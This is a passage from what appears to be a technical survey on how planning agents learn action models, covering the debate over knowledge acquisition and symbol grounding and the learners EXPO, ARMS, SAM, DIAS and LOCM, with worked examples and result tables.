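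Some critics doubt that acquisition was ever the main obstacle. Cullen and Bryman (1988) denied that it was the chief constraint on building expert systems. (Asai and Fukunaga cite the same paper for the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".) Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, report a British survey in which developers did not regard eliciting knowledge from experts as a problem in itself, but struggled to interpret, organise and represent what they had collected. Legal applications show this most clearly, because the knowledge is already in writing.

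Nwana and colleagues want to replace the bottleneck metaphor. Following the AI researcher William Clancey, they object that it suggests experts already have finished concepts in their heads that only need to pass through a narrow channel. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of acquisition methods, likewise describes acquisition as creating a conceptual model from what experts have said. Gaines, in *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition*, treats acquisition as a continuous part of skilled performance that cannot be separated into its own stage. Vlaanderen defends the metaphor and pictures human knowledge as a tangled mass in a bottle with a narrow neck, but traces the trouble to mismatches between people and machines, such as knowledge that experts cannot put into words, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

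The record of ETS, an automatic interviewing tool, supports the critics. It produced more than 500 prototype systems at Boeing in three years, typically in under two hours each, but it could elicit only simple classifications, and many of the associations it found were spurious.

If the critics are right, the case for discovery is stronger than the hours experts spend would suggest. Better interviews help little when nobody has formed the concepts yet. Ordinary machine learning may not help much either because, as Nwana and colleagues point out, an engineer still has to design the representation, define all the terms, encode the examples and supply background knowledge. Only a system that found some of its own terms would relieve people of that work.

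### Situations that nobody foresaw

Sometimes no model is available. Asai and Fukunaga give the example of autonomous spacecraft exploration, where no human may be present to write a model or a program that generates one. Their argument depends on three premises: the agent must have a model to act well, no existing model covers its situation, and nobody can supply one in time. If all three hold, the agent can act well only if it learns a model itself.

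The last premise is harder to satisfy than the spacecraft example suggests. When Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan, engineers on the ground designed and tested a new scenario overnight. If a spacecraft can wait safely for instructions, people can still write its models. The premise holds when their help would come too late, or when they know no more about the new situation than the agent does.

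"Unforeseen" situations also vary widely in difficulty, and only some require a new abstraction. If the delivery robot moves to a larger building with more packages, the lifted model already covers the new situation. If the new building forbids the robot to move while carrying anything, the model needs another precondition for move, but the existing predicate hand-empty will serve. If the robot slips on some of the floors, the model needs a new abstraction, because none of its five predicates can express which cells are safe.

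People do seem able to form such abstractions. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, points out that nothing like chess occurs in human evolutionary history, yet people effortlessly represent a chessboard as pieces on squares. Chess is an awkward example, though, because hardly anyone discovers its abstractions. A teacher or a book names the pieces and explains the legal moves, which amounts to a domain model in words. Beginners do only the recognition themselves, such as identifying a knight on a board they have never seen before.

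An agent without a teacher has to learn from experience. Asai and Fukunaga's Latplan system learns from pairs of images that show permitted moves, which somebody has to collect first. An agent alone in a new place would have to make the moves itself, including some that it could not undo.

### What the symbols stand for

Recognising a knight connects a symbol with something in the world, and a PDDL file does nothing to establish that connection. The names in the file are for the benefit of human readers. Here is the pick action from Delivery with every name replaced:

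```
(:action a2
  :parameters (?x - t1 ?y - t2)
  :precondition (and (p1 ?y) (p2 ?x ?y) (p5))
  :effect (and (p4 ?x) (not (p2 ?x ?y)) (not (p5))))
```

If someone renames the rest of the model and the problem instance in the same way, a planner finds the same three-step plan. It matches and replaces symbols by their form, so its search doesn't depend on p4 standing for a parcel in a gripper.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compares the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols and a reader who knows no other language never learns what any of them mean. Harnad answers the usual reply, that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in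 the right way, by arguing that making the right connections is nearly the whole problem of cognition. The proposed solution uses sensory detectors to pick out the features that reliably separate, say, horses from mules and donkeys, and the elementary symbols name the categories that the detectors find. A few detectors may be innate, but evolution could not anticipate every category, so most must be learned.

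Harnad wanted a theory of the mind. A delivery robot needs less, because it does not have to understand the word "holding". The planner's state just has to include that fact when a parcel is in the gripper and omit it otherwise, which an engineer can arrange with a pressure sensor and a few lines of code. But Asai and Fukunaga count six kinds of symbol in PDDL, including objects, predicates and actions, and each kind needs its own grounding mechanism. Someone who writes a model by hand must therefore also ground its symbols, and may choose predicates that no sensor on the robot can detect. Symbols that an agent builds from its own sensor readings are grounded from the start. This is an advantage of discovery, though it does not rule out grounding symbols by hand.

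### Who did the hard part

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against hand-written models in the essay *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He gave the example of a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang out of reach. A child who sees a photograph of the scene can suggest standing on the chair. A planning program is given only a few statements about a person, a chair and bananas, because its designers have already discarded everything else about the room. Brooks held that this abstraction is the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problem, which would mean that the designers have done the hard part and left the program only the search.

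Konidaris finds the same division of labour in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in about four hours by playing against itself, without specialist chess knowledge. People represented the problem for it as an eight-by-eight array, in which each square is empty or contains one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, and limited its actions to legal moves. A robot at a chessboard receives camera images and can only drive its motors. Konidaris considers the array perfectly appropriate for a chess program, but a general-purpose agent would have to construct something like it on its own.

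Brooks was right that an abstraction can hide a lot of work, but the remaining search can also be hard. Remote Agent's planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time even when its model was accurate. How much work the abstraction hides depends on the environment. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments for research on complete agents. An agent there receives names and commands as text, so the environment supplies much of the division into objects and actions, though the agent still has to find out what each command does.

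Crediting the designer also does not settle whether anything needs to change. A robot can deliver parcels reliably even if people chose every predicate, but its success is poor evidence that it could operate in a domain where they had chosen none.

Brooks wanted to build robots from layers of simple behaviours that connect sensing to action, with no central description of the world, rather than have them learn better symbols. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later clarification in which Brooks allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals. But engineers designed the behaviours, so Brooks's objection applies to these robots too.

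No learner meets the demand that agents discover their own abstractions, if it is taken strictly. META-DENDRAL found its own rules, but in a language of atoms and bonds that chemists had given it. Asai and Fukunaga try to assume as little as possible, but still require the task to be deterministic and each observation to show the whole state. Harnad allows for innate detectors in people. A standard that no learner can meet is useless for comparing them, so learners have to be judged by how much they discover for themselves. A reasonable test is whether the designer must add knowledge for each new domain. The assumption that actions have predictable effects holds in thousands of domains, while a predicate for parcels in a gripper applies to only a few.

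### A model that fits the robot

Konidaris starts from a dilemma. An agent that can do many things needs rich senses and many motors, but most single tasks become infeasible if it has to consider all that detail. The essay states this in terms of a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a learning agent's problem:

M = (S, A, R, T, γ).

Here S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for reaching state s′ from s by action a, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the agent prefers early rewards to late ones. For a general-purpose robot, S contains every possible combination of sensor readings and A contains every motor command. To make a task manageable, the robot must map S to a much smaller set of abstract states and combine motor commands into skills, such as picking up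 a parcel. Konidaris concludes that a generally intelligent agent must be able to construct such an abstract description for each new problem.

A planning problem with 200 true-or-false facts has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If only 30 of the facts matter for the task, an abstraction that keeps only those has 2³⁰ states, or 1,073,741,824. A program that examined a million states per second would need about 18 minutes to get through the smaller set and about 5 × 10⁴⁶ years to get through the larger one.

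These numbers exaggerate the benefit, because planners do not examine every possible state. If the other 170 facts record the colours of doors, which never change, they add no states to the search, but if they record the positions of switches that the robot can flip, each doubles the number of reachable states. By the same crude count, AlphaZero's array has 13⁶⁴ arrangements, about 2 × 10⁷¹, yet the program plays chess very well while visiting only a tiny fraction of them.

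The calculation also doesn't show who should choose the 30 facts. If they are already on a list of 200, a program can often select them. Konidaris describes methods that discard irrelevant variables from a given set or take a suitable abstraction from a library. But a camera doesn't supply such a list. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 true-or-false facts, none of which is "the parcel is in a1".

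The robot's body matters as well as the task. Suppose the delivery robot's gripper slips on anything heavier than two kilograms, and the parcel in a1 weighs three. The person who wrote the pick action assumed a stronger robot. The planner returns pick, move and drop, which is a valid plan in the model, but the gripper closes and rises without the parcel. None of the facts in the state has changed, so replanning produces the same plan.

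A learning program could not repair this general schema by adjusting its preconditions with the existing predicates. Suppose a one-kilogram parcel is next to the heavy one in a1, and the robot is also in a1 with its hand empty. The same predicates are true of both parcels, but pick works only on the lighter one. The model needs a new predicate, such as liftable. Whether a parcel is liftable depends on the robot, since both parcels would be liftable with a gripper that can hold five kilograms.

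An engineer who has the gripper's data sheet can add this predicate in a minute. The case for learning is stronger when the data sheet doesn't give the real limit, perhaps because the gripper has worn or smooth parcels slip at lower weights. The robot can then find out which parcels it can lift only by trying.

Konidaris holds that a chess robot should arrive at the same description of the board whatever its gripper, number of joints or camera angle. He also holds that an agent's symbols depend on its skills, because of the order in which it builds its abstractions. An agent that acquires skills first can then choose a description that supports planning with them, whereas one that first groups states together may create abstract states that none of its skills can reach. In a summary of this research, Konidaris calls the result "a formal link" between a robot's skills and its symbols. The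 two positions are compatible. Two robots that can move any piece to any square can share one set of symbols, but a robot whose gripper drops the heavier pieces needs an extra symbol.

If an agent builds its abstractions from skills, those abstractions depend on how it finds the skills, which Konidaris calls a very hard problem. Poorly chosen skills can slow learning. Finding the best set is NP-hard even in a very simple version of the problem, so no known method solves every case efficiently. When designers supply a robot's skills, they also supply a substantial part of its abstraction.

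### Planning with an incomplete model

A planner can sometimes allow for the gripper without learning anything. Kambhampati proposed "model-lite" planning, which requires less work from the modeller but may limit what the planner can do. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of it and used a very similar example. A robot carries balls between rooms, and the modeller suspects it has a fault that would let it lift only the light ones, but nobody can confirm this until the robot tries. The modeller therefore marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition and estimates the probability that it is a real one, with one half as the default.

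With K such uncertain preconditions and effects, there are 2ᴷ complete models that might be true. Nguyen and colleagues define the robustness of a plan π as the total probability of those in which it works:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every model Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

One of their examples is a plan with two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it turns out to need a condition that does not hold. The second may or may not achieve the goal. The plan fails only if the first action needs the missing condition and the second does not achieve the goal. If each of these has a probability of one half, the plan's robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the modeller is instead 90% sure that the first action needs the condition, the robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

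This uncertainty differs from bad luck because a gripper with the fault will fail on a heavy ball every time. Repeating the action gains nothing, so the plan has to include another way of reaching the goal. In one experiment, robots from up to five manufacturers were available to load heavy containers, and each make had a 70% chance of being unable to do so. A plan that uses k makes therefore has a robustness, or probability of success, of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With five makes available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan for 0.4. Two makes would have been enough for 0.51, but the planner used all five because it ignored action costs. In standard domains with gaps added at random, the planner had fewer chances to build in alternatives and had difficulty reaching the desired robustness in time.

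The method works only when the modeller knows where the gaps may be and has a word for what is missing. The ball domain already contained the predicate "light", but Delivery has no equivalent. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses missing knowledge by generating a weighted set of candidate models. One candidate, for instance, adds a precondition for placing an object. The planner then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across the set. *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning*, by Zhuo, Nguyen and Kambhampati, combines an incomplete model with a library of plans known to be correct. Both methods use examples to make up for what the modeller left out, which is already a step towards learning.

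### Symbols that people share

An agent that invents its own predicates may become harder to instruct. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) leave open whether AI systems need symbols for their internal reasoning, but argue that people need them to give advice and understand explanations. They think that exchanging raw data instead, such as images, videos and recorded movements, would put an intolerable load on people in complex tasks. Symbols that a system learns for its own use are no substitute, because they "may not make sense to humans."

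A set of symbols can be complete for a robot's skills and still lack a distinction that matters to its owner. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a predicate, g17, that is true of exactly the parcels it can lift, and its owner tells it to leave the fragile ones alone. The robot lifts fragile and sturdy parcels equally well, so its experience of lifting gave it no reason to tell them apart.

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a symbolic interface separate from whatever representation the system uses to make decisions. In one of their projects, users supply concepts along with positive and negative examples, from which a program learns to detect each concept. A user can then ask why the system did not choose the plan they expected. The program samples the system's opaque model or a simulator and looks for an explanation in the user's terms, such as a precondition that the expected plan would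 violate. If it finds none, it can conclude that the user's vocabulary may be incomplete.

This design lets an agent keep its own abstractions, but it brings back some of the knowledge acquisition that discovery was meant to remove, because people have to supply concepts and often examples of each. The detectors will also make mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest sharing the work through databases of concepts that many systems can use. They also recognise that a system with superhuman abilities might use distinctions for which people have no words, and would then have to teach people those distinctions.

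### Learned, symbolic or neither

The argument from unforeseen situations is the strongest reason for an agent to learn its model, but it applies only where nobody can supply one in time. The argument from fit shows that an agent must learn the parts of a model that it can discover only by trying, such as how much a worn gripper can lift. Neither argument requires the model to be symbolic, since a neural network could predict whether a lift will succeed without using any predicates. Konidaris suggests that deep networks succeed partly because their layers perform abstraction.

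The better reasons for symbols concern what people and planners can do with them. People need a shared vocabulary to instruct an agent and understand its explanations, but they need it for communicating with the agent, and they must help to supply it. Asai and Fukunaga want symbols because symbolic planners can guarantee that they will find a plan if one exists, or that they will find the shortest, which the purely neural systems of 2017 could not. These guarantees are only as good as the model, so a planner with the faulty Delivery model can guarantee the shortest plan and still send the robot to the wrong cell. The argument from fit supports symbols if the agent plans by putting skills in sequence. For such agents, Konidaris and colleagues constructed a description and proved it necessary and sufficient for computing the probability that the agent can carry out a given sequence of skills.

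The arguments about effort and credit do not show that a model must be learned or that it must be symbolic. The effort of writing models by hand is a reason to use any source that takes less work, such as an agent's own experience, a shared library or another program that writes PDDL. Brooks's argument limits what we can conclude about a planner's intelligence from its success, and he used it to argue for robots without such models.

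## ARMS and its successors: learning preconditions and effects when the predicates are given

The robot with the weak gripper needed a predicate, liftable, that nobody had given it. Learning is much easier when people have already chosen suitable predicates and named the actions and their parameters. The system then only has to learn which facts each action requires, adds and deletes. In Delivery, the parameters of the three actions allow 17 such facts, five each for pick and drop and seven for move. Under the usual STRIPS conventions, an action can ignore a fact, require it, require and delete it, or add it. That gives 4¹⁷ possible models, or about 17 billion. But pick has only 1,024 possible schemas, and a few good observations rule out most of them.

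### EXPO: repair by experiment

Gil (1992), in *Acquiring domain knowledge for planning by experimentation*, considered it virtually impossible to write down all the relevant knowledge for a complex task in advance. Gil's system, EXPO, therefore started from an approximate hand-written model and corrected it while carrying out plans. It compared the expected state with the observed one and treated any difference as a sign of a fault in the model. If several explanations were possible, it planned an experiment to choose between them.

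Suppose Delivery has a sixth predicate, charger, which is true of cells with a charging point, and the modeller forgot to make hand-empty a precondition of pick. The robot, holding a box in a cell without a charger, tries to pick up a parcel and fails. Every earlier pick succeeded with an empty hand in a cell with a charger, so either fact could be the missing precondition. A good experiment is to put down the box and try again in the same cell. If the robot now lifts the parcel, the missing precondition was hand-empty.

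*Learning by Experimentation*, Gil's 1994 paper on EXPO, reports much better predictions in several domains, even when up to half of the initial domain knowledge was missing. This is model repair in Bercher and colleagues' terms, because the system starts with a model that already solves some problems. People still had to supply a large part of the domain knowledge, and the robot had to work where a failed action did little harm.

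Researchers still use this kind of learning by acting. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), an agent takes 25 steps in each training problem, up to 250 in total. For comparison, the experimenters collect the same number of random actions, as well as traces from a planner that has the correct model.

### Three uses of pick

A learner can also work from a record of someone else's actions. Suppose it has the complete states before and after three successful uses of pick, and the predicates include charger and fragile. In the table, ?p replaces the package and ?c replaces the cell. The table omits facts about other objects because the schema has no variables for them.

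| Observed use | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| pick(parcel, a1) | robot-at(?c), at(?p, ?c), hand-empty, charger(?c), fragile(?p) | robot-at(?c), holding(?p), charger(?c), fragile(?p) |
| pick(box, b2) | robot-at(?c), at(?p, ?c), hand-empty, charger(?c) | robot-at(?c), holding(?p), charger(?c) |
| pick(vase, a1) | robot-at(?c), at(?p, ?c), hand-empty, charger(?c), fragile(?p) | robot-at(?c), holding(?p), charger(?c), fragile(?p) |

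The learner keeps as preconditions the facts that were true before every use: robot-at(?c), at(?p, ?c), hand-empty and charger(?c). It discards fragile(?p) because the box was not fragile. The effects are the differences between the two columns. Pick adds holding(?p) and deletes at(?p, ?c) and hand-empty.

The effects are right, but charger(?c) is a false precondition. It remains only because all three packages happened to be in cells with chargers. One successful pick in a cell without a charger would remove it, but more picks in a1 or b2 would not.

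Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, state exactly how much such data can establish. Write s for a state before action a and s′ for the state after it, and let a state list false facts as well as true ones. Then

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s  and  ⋃ (s′ ∖ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′,

where the intersections and the union run over all observed uses of a. The data can show that a fact is not a precondition, but successful uses alone can never show that it is one. Any change must be an effect, but an effect that was already true before every use leaves no visible change.

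In the grids used so far, every passage works in both directions, so adjacent(?to, ?from) is true before every move and the learner keeps it as an extra precondition, however many examples it sees. This does no harm in those grids, but in a grid with a one-way passage, the learned model would wrongly rule out moving through it.

### ARMS: plans without the states in between

Recording the complete state after every action takes a lot of work, and sometimes a person would have to label each state. In *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007) presented ARMS, a system that doesn't need those records. People supply the predicates, the actions' names and parameter types, and a set of successful plans, each with its initial state and goal. ARMS can also use any facts observed in between.

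ARMS turns this material into logical constraints on the unknown model. Some apply to any sensible action: it may not add a fact that it requires, and it may delete only facts that it requires. Others come from observed facts. If holding(parcel) is true at some point in a plan, an earlier action must have added it, and the action just before that point can't have deleted it. A third group comes from the assumption that the plans work and contain no pointless steps. Every precondition must have a source, and if two actions often occur together, there should be a reason. For a pair aᵢ, aⱼ, ARMS looks for a fact p such that

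(p ∈ preᵢ ∩ preⱼ and p ∉ delᵢ) or (p ∈ addᵢ ∩ preⱼ) or (p ∈ delᵢ ∩ addⱼ).

Either both actions require p and the first does not delete it, or the first adds p and the second requires it, or the first deletes p and the second adds it back.

In the three-step Delivery plan of pick, move and drop, pick and drop share only the parcel, so holding(parcel) is the natural candidate for the fact that links them. It was false at the start, and pick comes first, so pick can't require it. Pick can't delete it either, because an action may delete only what it requires. The remaining explanation, that pick adds holding(parcel) and drop requires it, is correct, and it can be inferred without observing the states between the actions.

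Most cases are less clear, and some constraints are only guesses, so they may contradict each other. ARMS gives each constraint a weight, which for a pair of actions depends on how often the pair occurs. A program called a weighted MAX-SAT solver then searches for the assignment of facts to lists that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

Yang and colleagues tested ARMS on six domains from the 2002 planning competition, with 160 plans for learning and 40 for testing in each round. They measured two things on the test plans. The error rate is the share of preconditions that were false, according to the learned model, when their action came up. The redundancy rate is the share of added facts that no later action used. With no intermediate states, the results were:

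| Domain | Error rate | Redundancy rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel | 0% | 9% | 7 |
| Driverlog | 5% | 4% | 21 |
| Depots | 19% | 11% | 7 |
| Satellite | 26% | 7% | 4 |
| Freecell | 47% | 47% | 389 |
| Rover | 67% | 8% | 168 |

In the last two domains, ARMS could use only the most frequent pairs, because the full problem was too large for the computer. Using 160 plans instead of 32 hardly changed the error rates, so a lack of examples was probably not the main cause of the errors. Observing some of the intermediate facts helped more, but computation took longer.

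The error rate is also a lenient measure, because a plan can't violate a precondition that the model lacks. In the learned model of Depots, loading a crate onto a truck adds the fact that the crate is at the depot, and driving the truck away does not remove that fact. This resembles the faulty move in Delivery, which left the robot in two cells at once. Yang and colleagues did not generate new plans with the learned models, which they expected experts to edit first.

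### Learning as a planning problem

*Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) translates the learning task into a planning problem that an ordinary planner can solve. The first actions in the plan write a domain model, and the later actions test it.

At the start, every schema has all possible preconditions and no effects. For pick, the preconditions are robot-at(?c), at(?p, ?c), adjacent(?c, ?c), holding(?p) and hand-empty. The planner can write the correct schema in five steps, by removing adjacent(?c, ?c) and holding(?p) from the preconditions, making holding(?p) an added fact, and marking at(?p, ?c) and hand-empty for deletion. Once all the schemas are ready, the planner applies them from the initial state of each example and has to reach the recorded final state. Any solution therefore contains a model that explains the examples.

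This method can start from a partly written model and learn from whole plans or just pairs of initial and final states. With only pairs, the planner must also infer which actions took place, and many models fit the data. Suppose the only evidence is that the robot and the parcel began in a1 and ended in a2, with the robot's hand empty both times. A model in which drop removes a parcel from one cell and pick places it in another would explain this. Observed actions would rule out that model, but adding them, or adding more examples, makes the planning problem larger.

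### Models that never permit a failing action

Stern and Juba consider cases in which a failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body. Such cases rule out both EXPO-style experiments and a draft model with an unknown number of errors, so Stern and Juba keep every precondition that the data have not disproved.

The first version of this method learned propositional models. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extended it to lifted models under the name SAM. SAM works much as described for pick above, but it also considers negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false. Each action schema starts with every possible precondition, positive and negative, and no effects. SAM removes a precondition if the action ever succeeded when that precondition was not satisfied, and adds every observed change as an effect.

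A learned model M′ is safe with respect to the real model M if, for every state s and action a,

pre_M′(a) ⊆ s implies pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s).

Whenever the learned model permits an action, the action is possible and has the predicted result. It is possible because every real precondition was satisfied before each successful use, so the algorithm never removes one. The predicted result is correct even if an effect went unnoticed. That can happen only if the fact the effect makes true already held before every observed use, in which case the fact is still among the learned preconditions. The model therefore permits the action only where the unnoticed effect would change nothing.

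However, the planner may report no plan for a problem that has one. With the three observations in the table, SAM keeps charger(?c) as a precondition of pick, so the robot never collects a parcel from a cell without a charger. Dropping the condition would be risky, because the data are consistent with the gripper needing the charging point. Juba and colleagues prove that no safe model consistent with the same data permits more than theirs.

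They also calculate how many examples make such refusals rare. Let N be the number of facts that the parameters allow, added up over all the actions. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model fails on at most a share ε of future problems, it is enough to observe

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

solved problems, with their complete states. The 3 appears because each fact can be required true, required false or not required, and likewise for effects, which makes 3²ᴺ possible models. A model that would fail on more than a share ε of problems has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m examples, and the formula makes m large enough to cover all such models together.

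For Delivery, N is 17, so 807 examples are enough for ε = δ = 5%, regardless of the grid size or the number of packages. The 2017 bound for propositional models gives about 32 million for the ten-by-ten grid with 20 packages, because it counts every concrete action separately. These are worst-case figures. In an experiment on 12 competition domains, SAM needed at most two traces per domain to recover the real model.

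The two guarantees depend on different assumptions. Safety holds in a new building as long as actions work the same way there. The limit on failures holds only if future problems resemble past ones. If all the old packages were near chargers and the new ones are not, the robot may act safely but solve very few of the new problems. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) pairs the cautious model with an optimistic one, which can also learn from failed actions. If a problem can be solved in reality, it also has a plan under the optimistic model, though the plan that model produces may fail.

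### Noisy and partial traces

SAM's guarantee also depends on correct observations, because one wrong reading is enough to remove a real precondition permanently. If the sensors misreport each fact once in 100 readings, a real precondition survives n uses with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 uses. The probability that all three preconditions of pick survive 100 uses is only 5%, and it falls further with more data. *A review of learning planning action models* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2018) also mentions errors from experts who label traces wrongly.

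One remedy is to replace yes-or-no decisions with probabilities. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, do this with a neural network called DIAS. Let x be 1 if a fact is true before an action and 0 if it is false. The network predicts its value afterwards as

x + p · ((1 − x) · q_add − x · q_del),

where p is the probability that the preconditions hold, and q_add and q_del are the probabilities that the action adds or deletes the fact. Training adjusts these probabilities to reduce the prediction errors. A single wrong reading shifts them slightly, and later readings can shift them back.

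DIAS also handles an unusual kind of partial trace, in which the states are complete but the log may contain only the word "pick", without the package or the cell. The network has to infer the objects from what changed. People still supply all the predicates, and Reiter and colleagues regard the method as a step towards learning from images.

Learners designed for noisy data may do worse than others when the data are clean. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) compared four learners on 20 competition domains, with ten complete and noise-free traces for each. Two of the four, ROSAME and NOLAM, were designed for noisy observations. Averaged over the domains, a planner solved 54% of the test problems with ROSAME's models, 75% with NOLAM's, 80% with SAM's and 90% with OffLAM's. Stern and colleagues think that ROSAME's design for noise probably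 explains why it missed real preconditions in some domains, but they also did not tune its settings, which matters for a neural network. Because all the traces were noise-free, the comparison cannot show which learner would do best with faulty sensors.

SAM was the only one of the four that never led to a failed plan. OffLAM scored higher partly because its designers built in the assumption that no action has negative preconditions. This happens to be true of all 20 domains, but SAM has to use the data to rule out each possible negative precondition.

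### Resemblance and usefulness

The usual way to judge a learned model is to compare it line by line with a hand-written one. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are in the original, and recall is the share of original preconditions that the learner found. The learned pick with the false charger condition has a precision of 3/4, and the learned move with the extra adjacent(?to, ?from) has a precision of 2/3. Both have a recall of 1. But the move schema works perfectly in a grid of two-way passages, while the pick schema makes some problems unsolvable. The hand-written model that forgot to delete the robot's old position scores 100% on preconditions and lacks only one effect, but its plans send the robot to the wrong cell.

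The 2025 comparison contains many such reversals:

| Domain and learner | Precision | Recall | Problems solved | Plans that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39 | 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0% | 100% |
| Nomystery, SAM | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Satellite, SAM | 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

In the Goldminer domain, one action deletes a fact, but in every trace the fact was already false when the action was taken. OffLAM therefore left the deletion out of its model, and every plan made with that model failed. SAM kept a precondition that the fact be false. This extra precondition made SAM's model less similar to the original, but it also made the plans work, which is consistent with its safety proof.

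Stern and colleagues also suggest testing a model's predictions by taking states from real traces and checking whether the model is right about which actions are possible and what they do. This needs no hand-written model for comparison, but it can also mislead. SAM's model permitted 77% of the possible actions in Satellite, averaged over the schemas, and 67% in Nomystery, yet the planner solved every problem in Satellite and none in Nomystery. Whether the planner succeeds therefore depends on which actions the model forbids.

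A planner also tends to use errors that make the goal easier to reach, as it did with the faulty move in Delivery. A model can therefore predict well on ordinary traces and still lead to plans that fail. The direct test is to give the model to a planner and carry out the plans, although the result also depends on the planner, the problems and the time allowed.

Even the prediction test requires the learned model and the test states to use the same predicates. Stern and colleagues could not see how to apply it to LOCM and SIFT, which learn from action sequences alone and construct their own description of the state.

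## LOCM and SIFT: learning predicates from action sequences alone

ARMS and SAM learn what each action requires and changes, but only in terms of predicates that people have chosen. A few systems also learn the predicates, from only a log of action names and the objects each action involved. The log does not describe any states, but it does show the order of the actions. If a robot never picks up the same parcel twice without dropping it in between, picking it up must change some property of the parcel, and dropping it must change that property back. A learner can introduce a new predicate to represent that property.

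### LOCM: a state machine for each kind of object

LOCM, short for Learning Object-Centred Models, dates from 2009. Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013), in *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, explain it with a world in which someone changes a tyre, using tools from the boot of a car. With clearer object names, their example log looks like this:

```
open(boot1)   fetch_jack(jack1, boot1)      fetch_wrench(wrench1, boot1)  close(boot1)
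open(boot2)   fetch_wrench(wrench2, boot2)  fetch_jack(jack2, boot2)      close(boot2)
close(boot3)  open(boot3)
```

(The paper prints the last two actions in both orders, but the derivation works only with this one.) LOCM checks only whether two names are the same, not what they mean.

LOCM first groups the objects into sorts. It assumes that objects in the same position of the same action are of the same kind, so the three boots form one sort, the jacks another and the wrenches a third. A single entry such as close(wrench1) would merge the wrenches and the boots into one sort.

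It then builds a state machine for each sort, which is a diagram of the states an object can be in and the actions that move it between them. LOCM assumes that an action always takes an object from one particular state to one particular state, possibly the same one. At first it gives each action its own state before and its own state after. For the boots, this makes eight states:

| Action | State before | State after |
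|---|---|---|
| open | S1 | S2 |
| close | S3 | S4 |
| fetch_jack | S5 | S6 |
| fetch_wrench | S7 | S8 |

The state after one action on a boot must be the state before the next action on that boot. The log for boot1 therefore gives S2 = S5, S6 = S7 and S8 = S3. In boot2's log, the wrench came out before the jack, which gives S2 = S7, S8 = S5 and S6 = S3. Together these equations merge six states into one. The log for boot3 gives S4 = S1. Two states remain, which a person would call open and closed, and the state machine allows fetching a tool only from an open boot.

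A state machine alone can't express where a wrench is, so LOCM looks for objects that consecutive actions share. Whenever someone puts a wrench away and later fetches it, both actions have the same boot as an argument, so LOCM attaches a boot to the state in between as a parameter. It attaches none to the state of a wrench in use, because people may fetch a wrench from one boot and return it to another. LOCM discards a proposed parameter after one counterexample. It also removes a parameter if an object can enter the state through an action that doesn't give the parameter a value. For example, a wheel hub can reach the same state when someone does up its nuts or when someone jacks it up, but the jacking-up action doesn't include the nuts as an argument.

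Finally, each state becomes a predicate. The action of putting a wrench away comes out like this:

```
(:action putaway_wrench
  :parameters (?w - wrench ?b - container)
  :precondition (and (wrench_state1 ?w) (container_state1 ?b))
  :effect (and (wrench_state0 ?w ?b) (not (wrench_state1 ?w))))
```

Here wrench_state1 means that someone has the wrench, wrench_state0 that it is in a particular boot, and container_state1 that the boot is open.

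Some conditions don't belong to any named object. In one version of the card game Freecell, the player must put a card down before picking up another, but the player's hand is not a parameter of any action. LOCM therefore adds an imaginary object to every action and builds a state machine for it too. If this machine has more than one state, the states become predicates without arguments, like hand-empty in Delivery.

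### Five test domains

Cresswell and colleagues tested LOCM on five domains. They counted a result as settled if doubling the length of the log did not change it.

| Domain | Source of the log | Actions until state machines settled | Actions until parameters settled | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre-world | Random actions | About 100 | About 2,000 | Equivalent to the original, with redundant states for the jack |
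| Blocks World | Random actions | About 50 | About 300 | Equivalent to the original |
| Driverlog | Competition plans | About 200 | About 3,000 | Does not distinguish trucks with and without a driver |
| Freecell, competition version | Competition plans | Not reported | Not reported | Does not distinguish the bottom card of a column from the others |
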